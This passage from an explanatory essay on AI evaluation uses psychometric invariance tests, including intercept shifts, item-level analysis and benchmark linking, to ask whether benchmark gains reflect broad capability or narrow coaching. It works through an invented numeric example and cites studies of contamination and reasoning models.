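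Broad capability doesn't require a single general ability. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor, which is a statistical summary of scores, from a general ability that would cause those scores. A model could be useful in many fields without such an ability. If developers taught a model law, medicine, accounting and engineering one at a time, and it could do each kind of work outside the tests, its capability would be broad even if learning one field didn't help it with the others. A person doesn't have time to learn so many professions, but developers can keep training the same model while retaining the skills it already has. To do this, they must find a way to train each skill, which is much harder when the quality of the work takes months to become clear or experts disagree about it.

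## How to test whether a benchmark jump is broad

Researchers can test whether a new training method raised general capability or worked like coaching by using the invariance test that psychologists use to compare generations. The two groups would be models from before and after the method.

### An invented example

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare because no model can score above 100 per cent. Researchers therefore often convert scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, 50 per cent is 0 and 90 per cent is about 2.2. A gain of 0.5 takes a model from 50 to about 62 per cent, or from 90 to about 94.

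In this invented example, researchers know the loadings of five benchmarks from earlier models. A group of models trained with a new method scores higher on all five than a similar group trained without it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the group trained without the method averages 50 per cent on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Loading | New score | Observed gain in log-odds | Gain expected if capability rises by 0.5 | Difference |
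|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 62% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 61% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 82% | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| E | 0.5 | 56% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | 64% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

A rise of 0.5 in general capability explains four of the gains exactly. On benchmark D, it explains 0.30 of the 1.50 gain, and the remaining 1.20 is an intercept shift. On average, general capability accounts for 0.38 of the 0.62 gain, or about 61 per cent.

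The method of correlated vectors would wrongly suggest that general capability had not risen, because the correlation between the loadings and the gains is about −0.26. An index that assumes equal intercepts, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, would overstate the rise. The single rise in capability that best fits all five gains by least squares is 0.74, nearly 50% more than the true rise, because benchmark D raises the estimate.

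As with the Danish draftees, the split between capability and intercept depends on which benchmarks researchers assume kept their intercepts. If only D had kept its intercept, capability would have risen by 2.5 and the other four intercepts would have fallen by 1.0 to 2.0. Falls that large would be hard to explain, so the simpler version is more believable. But if developers had coached their models on four of the five benchmarks, the uncoached one could look like the exception.

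If D is a coding benchmark and a customer wants a coding tool, the whole gain of 1.50 on D may still be useful, including the shift of 1.20. The shift is evidence only against the claim that the models have improved at everything.

Researchers often don't compare intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, cite a count of 110 invariance studies published in 2005, of which only 27 tested intercepts. They also reanalysed a Dutch children's intelligence test. Earlier researchers had found equal loadings and little bias against children from ethnic minorities, but when Wicherts and Dolan also compared intercepts, they found quite severe bias. The studies that found one dominant factor among AI models didn't compare intercepts either.

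### Too few models and too few scores

Individual models' strengths and weaknesses average out across a large group, but not when researchers compare one new model with one old one. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how fast AI prices are falling, fitted a similar statistical model to 4,605 benchmark scores. A typical score differed by about 0.45 in log-odds from what the AI model's capability predicted. If such differences are independent, the gain from one model to another will typically differ from the expected gain by about 0.6, even without coaching. The shift of 1.20 on benchmark D is only about twice that, so comparing a single pair of models could easily mislead. Averaging over ten independent pairs would reduce the typical difference to about 0.2.

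Independent models are scarce, however. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Only 869 were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Models in the same family usually share much of their training data, so ten related models provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. The models in the two groups should also be similar in size, because Kearns found that the dominant factor in benchmark scores partly reflects model size.

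A benchmark can also be too easy to measure further gains in strong models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from 11 benchmarks and the ability of models on the same scale. The hardest questions rarely exceeded 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3 and other leading models of the time were well above 3.0. In the simplest version of item response theory, a model at 3.0 answers a question at 1.0 correctly almost nine times in ten. A further rise in ability would barely raise scores on such a benchmark, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the rise was narrow. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes a way to track ability over time as the set of tests changes, so that researchers can replace benchmarks that have become too easy.

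Most scores are also missing. Zhu's data cover 782 models and 64 benchmarks but include scores for fewer than 4,000 of the roughly 50,000 possible combinations. Zhu had too few scores to establish whether the benchmarks measure one ability or several. The gaps are not random either, because developers supplied about a quarter of the scores. A developer that publishes only its best results can hide the benchmarks on which its model barely improved.

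Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results is another source of error. Paquin and Jain took the 50 models with the highest overall MMLU scores and found that 11 of them were not in the top 50 on science, technology and mathematics. About as many models dropped out when they used arbitrary groups of subjects of the same size, so the difference in rankings is weak evidence that science, technology and mathematics need a different ability. Someone who looks through enough subsets will probably find one on which a new model has hardly improved and another on which it has improved a lot. To avoid this, researchers can choose the benchmarks and write down the expected gains before they see the new scores.

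### Testing one question at a time

Researchers can also look for intercept shifts in single questions, which psychologists call differential item functioning, as Oberleiter and colleagues did with the German pupils' reasoning test. Such a shift would occur if newer and older models had the same average score on a benchmark, but 80 per cent of the newer models and only 50 per cent of the older ones solved a question.

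A benchmark may have thousands of questions, so this approach allows many more comparisons than five average scores. But it doesn't add any models, and questions on the same subject aren't independent. Paquin and Jain found that features of a question's wording predicted its difficulty better in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The odds of this difference arising by chance seemed to be below 1 in 10,000 when they treated each question as independent, but were about 8 in 100 when they treated each subject as a unit.

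*Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a review from 2025, describes the search for differential item functioning across model families as "still nascent". Paquin and Jain have since run such a search on MMLU. They sorted models into ten levels of overall ability and compared three families with Meta's Llama models at each level. Between 30 and 45 per cent of the questions were noticeably easier or harder for one family than for Llama models of the same ability. Models with the same overall score therefore often solve different questions.

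This alone doesn't show that anyone coached a model. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) estimates similar differences and cautions that they don't show that a question is unfair or what caused the difference. Its method compares each model family with the average of all families on a question, so it would treat a question that had leaked equally into every family's training data as an easy question.

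Paquin and Jain also compared generations of models by estimating each question's difficulty from the results of 99 early models and again from those of 606 newer ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. If the questions' relative difficulty had not changed, measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation to about 0.97. Most questions therefore kept roughly the same relative difficulty, but some changed a good deal. Even the newer models predate OpenAI's o1-preview, so the comparison provides little evidence about today's reasoning models.

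The same data offer slight evidence that training can have uneven effects. For 84 per cent of the models, ability in science and mathematics was within a quarter of a standard deviation of ability in other subjects. The models that did unusually well in science and mathematics included some that Paquin and Jain describe as tuned for reasoning. One of them, Qwen2-72B, was 0.88 standard deviations better in those subjects than in the others. But this compares different models, not the same model before and after such tuning.

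Leaks are especially hard to detect by comparing old models with new ones, because newer models are both more likely to have seen a published question and more capable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model's performance on the original question with its performance on a paraphrase. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a better result on the original suggests memorisation. But paraphrases, like fresh problems of the same type, can't reveal coaching.

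Leaks may change a question's loading as well as its intercept. *BenchMarker* (2026) controlled for models' overall ability and found that leaked multiple-choice questions were easier than others and worse at separating strong models from weak ones. A weak model that has memorized the answer does as well as a strong one. If many questions leak, the benchmark's scores will depend less on capability than before, and the intercept shift alone will not fully describe the change.

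### Models before and after reasoning training

Nobody appears to have published an invariance test that compares models before and after reasoning training on a varied set of benchmarks. The closest study, *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares models released before and after o1-preview in September 2024 on competitive programming.

Meng and colleagues examined METR's data on how often models complete tasks of different lengths. Before reasoning models, success rates rose fastest on tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. Afterwards they rose fastest on much longer tasks, as if the new models had made special progress on difficult work. Meng and colleagues calculated how success rates would have changed if a single ability had risen and the difficulty of every task had stayed the same.

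| Time a skilled person needs | Yearly rise before September 2024, in percentage points | Yearly rise afterwards | Rise afterwards predicted from a single ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The single ability reproduces most of the change. A rise in ability has little visible effect on tasks that models almost always or almost never complete, and a large effect on those in between. As models improve, longer tasks move into that middle range. The match is rough, since the predicted rise for tasks of one to four minutes is nearly twice the observed rise. But on the longest tasks, models improved faster than predicted.

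That extra improvement may come from the software used to run the models rather than the models themselves. METR's tasks require agent software that lets a model use tools and take many steps, and newer models usually run with newer software. On the longest tasks, only one model from after September 2024 used software that earlier models had also used, and it wasn't a reasoning model. Comparing the two periods therefore measures the combined effect of better models and better software.

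Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, because models answer them without agent software. People had also rated the problems' difficulty before any model tried them. The data cover 1,055 problems and 66 models, 14 released before o1-preview and 52 after. The researchers estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then used that estimate to predict its performance on the hard ones.

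The newer models beat this prediction by about 0.40 in log-odds, which would raise the share of hard problems solved from roughly 18 to 25 per cent. Leaked problems are an unlikely explanation, because the estimate was somewhat larger for problems published after a model's release, though these were only 15 per cent of the data.

Treating the problems as a random sample gives the estimate a 95 per cent interval of 0.16 to 0.67, but treating the 11 model families as the sample widens it to −0.25 to 0.73, which includes zero. Without OpenAI's models, the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15, both before a small correction for bias. The estimate also assumes that success on hard problems depends on ability as strongly as success on easier ones. If it depended on ability about a fifth more strongly, the extra gain would disappear, although in the data the dependence appears to be weaker.

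Even if the effect is real, reasoning training may not have caused it, because models released after September 2024 differ from earlier ones in other ways. Meng and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models of the same period and found that the reasoning models had a further advantage of about 0.29 on hard problems. In an earlier version of the data, which included fewer models from one large family, the difference was slightly negative.

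The study gives some support to both sides. Most of the change in METR's data fits a rise in one ability, as the broad account predicts. A single number slightly understates progress on hard programming problems, but the extra gain there doesn't look like the usual effect of coaching, which tends to help with familiar, routine questions. All the problems in the main comparison come from programming contests, so the study can't show whether the ability that rose is general or specific to programming.

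A similar study in other fields would be hard to do now. Meng and colleagues tried mathematics competitions but found at most two older models per contest. Companies have also withdrawn the leading models of that period, so researchers can't test them on new benchmarks.

Another way is to use openly available models, which anyone can keep running. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) makes six comparisons between reasoning models and matched models without reasoning training, on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and formal logic. In the cleanest case, two reasoning models with different training share the same comparison model. The researchers used these pairs to study what happens inside models as they solve problems, but the same design would suit an invariance test. The test would also need fields where answers are hard to check automatically,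 such as law, medicine and writing, because a program can mark answers in all three of the study's fields.

### Linking old benchmarks to new ones

The best models of 2023 and 2026 have seldom taken the same tests, so researchers have to link their scores through benchmarks that models from both periods have taken. If the newer models were coached on one of these linking benchmarks, they will seem to have improved more than they have, and this error will affect every comparison that depends on that benchmark.

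Zhu used ten linking benchmarks, each with at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after. For each pair of benchmarks, Zhu ranked the models with scores on both. The median correlation between the rankings was 0.81, so the benchmarks mostly rank models similarly. The weak correlations all involved GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and older tests of knowledge. Arithmetic and factual knowledge may therefore be partly separate abilities. If so, the apparent size of a jump depends on which kind of benchmark links the two periods.

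Zhu then tested the linking benchmarks for intercept shifts between models released in different years, after allowing for scores near the ceiling. Six of the nine benchmarks with enough data showed such shifts. Questions leaking into training data would produce this result, but so could differences in how developers trained models from different years. A better test would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten benchmarks because nearly all the models were newer than the benchmark.

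When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But the distances between models did change, which affected Zhu's estimate of how fast the price of a given level of capability is falling. When Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the estimated fall was about 59 per cent a year with all ten benchmarks and about 32 per cent without the six. Under the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

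A leaderboard can therefore rank models reliably and still give a poor idea of how much better the newest model is. Claims about a jump depend on the distances between models, and a stable ranking is little evidence that those are right. Removing the suspect benchmarks left the average improvement almost unchanged, at about 1.5 standard deviations, but this comparison would not reveal a uniform shrinking of all the distances, because each version of the scale has its own standard deviation.

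### Judging a new model

People judging a new model can rarely run a full invariance test, but they can combine several simpler checks, none of which is enough by itself.

| Check | Suggests a broader gain | Suggests a narrower gain | What the check cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare gains across existing benchmarks | Gains follow the loadings, even on tasks unlike those in training | One or two benchmarks account for most of the average gain | Whether all the benchmarks share a feature that the model trained on, such as automatic marking |
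| Use a new test that developers could not prepare for | The gain is about as large as the test's loading predicts | The gain is much smaller | Whether the model has improved at work unlike the new test |
| Reword the questions or write new ones of the same type | The score stays the same | The score falls | Whether practice on that type of question helps with anything else |
| Run old and new models with the same software and settings | The gap between them remains | Most of the gap disappears | How the new model performs with software designed for it |
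| Measure results in practical work | Work improves in several fields, including some with no checkable answers | Work hardly improves even where nothing else is holding it back | How much of a small improvement is due to delays and bottlenecks outside the model |

A new test can change the estimate a lot. Suppose researchers add to the invented example a sixth benchmark, F, which has a loading of 0.7 and tests a kind of work that developers could not prepare for. If general capability really rose by 0.5, scores on F should rise by 0.35, or from 50 to about 59 per cent. If they rise that much, the original estimate of 61 per cent looks sound.

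But if F rises by only 0.10, to about 52.5 per cent, and has kept its intercept, general capability rose by about 0.14. That increase accounts for only 0.11 of the average gain of 0.62 on the first five benchmarks, or about 18 per cent. The close fit on A, B, C and E would then have come mostly from something that those benchmarks share with the training tasks but F does not.

One new test can also mislead. Models may do badly on F because it requires an unfamiliar answer format, which would lower F's intercept and hide part of a real gain. With 500 questions, chance would typically move the difference between two models' scores by about three percentage points, so the two outcomes for F, which differ by only six points, would be hard to distinguish. Several new tests in different fields would deal with both problems better than one large test.

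The new tests should also depend on general capability. Zhu estimated models' abilities from their answers to individual questions on five benchmarks and compared these with their general capability. The median correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10. Scores on a test like that would hardly change even if general capability rose a lot, so a flat chess score would be poor evidence that a gain was narrow. To estimate how strongly a new test depends on general capability, researchers need scores from a range of earlier models, and the test can't be so hard that nearly all of those models score zero.

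Measuring practical results avoids having to choose a benchmark, but human bottlenecks can hide an improvement. A company could reduce this problem by randomly assigning similar jobs to an old and a new model, with the same staff and procedures for both. It could then compare the time people spent on corrections and the quality of the finished work. An improvement in drafting contracts or planning projects would be better evidence of breadth than an equal improvement in coding. Even so, one company's jobs are a small sample of all the work people might give a model.

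Developers have information that outsiders lack, and they could make these judgements easier by testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same software and on benchmarks that an outside group chose beforehand. If several developers published such comparisons, including results for the benchmarks on which their models didn't improve, researchers could estimate the intercept shifts directly instead of inferring them from models that also differ in age, size and training data.
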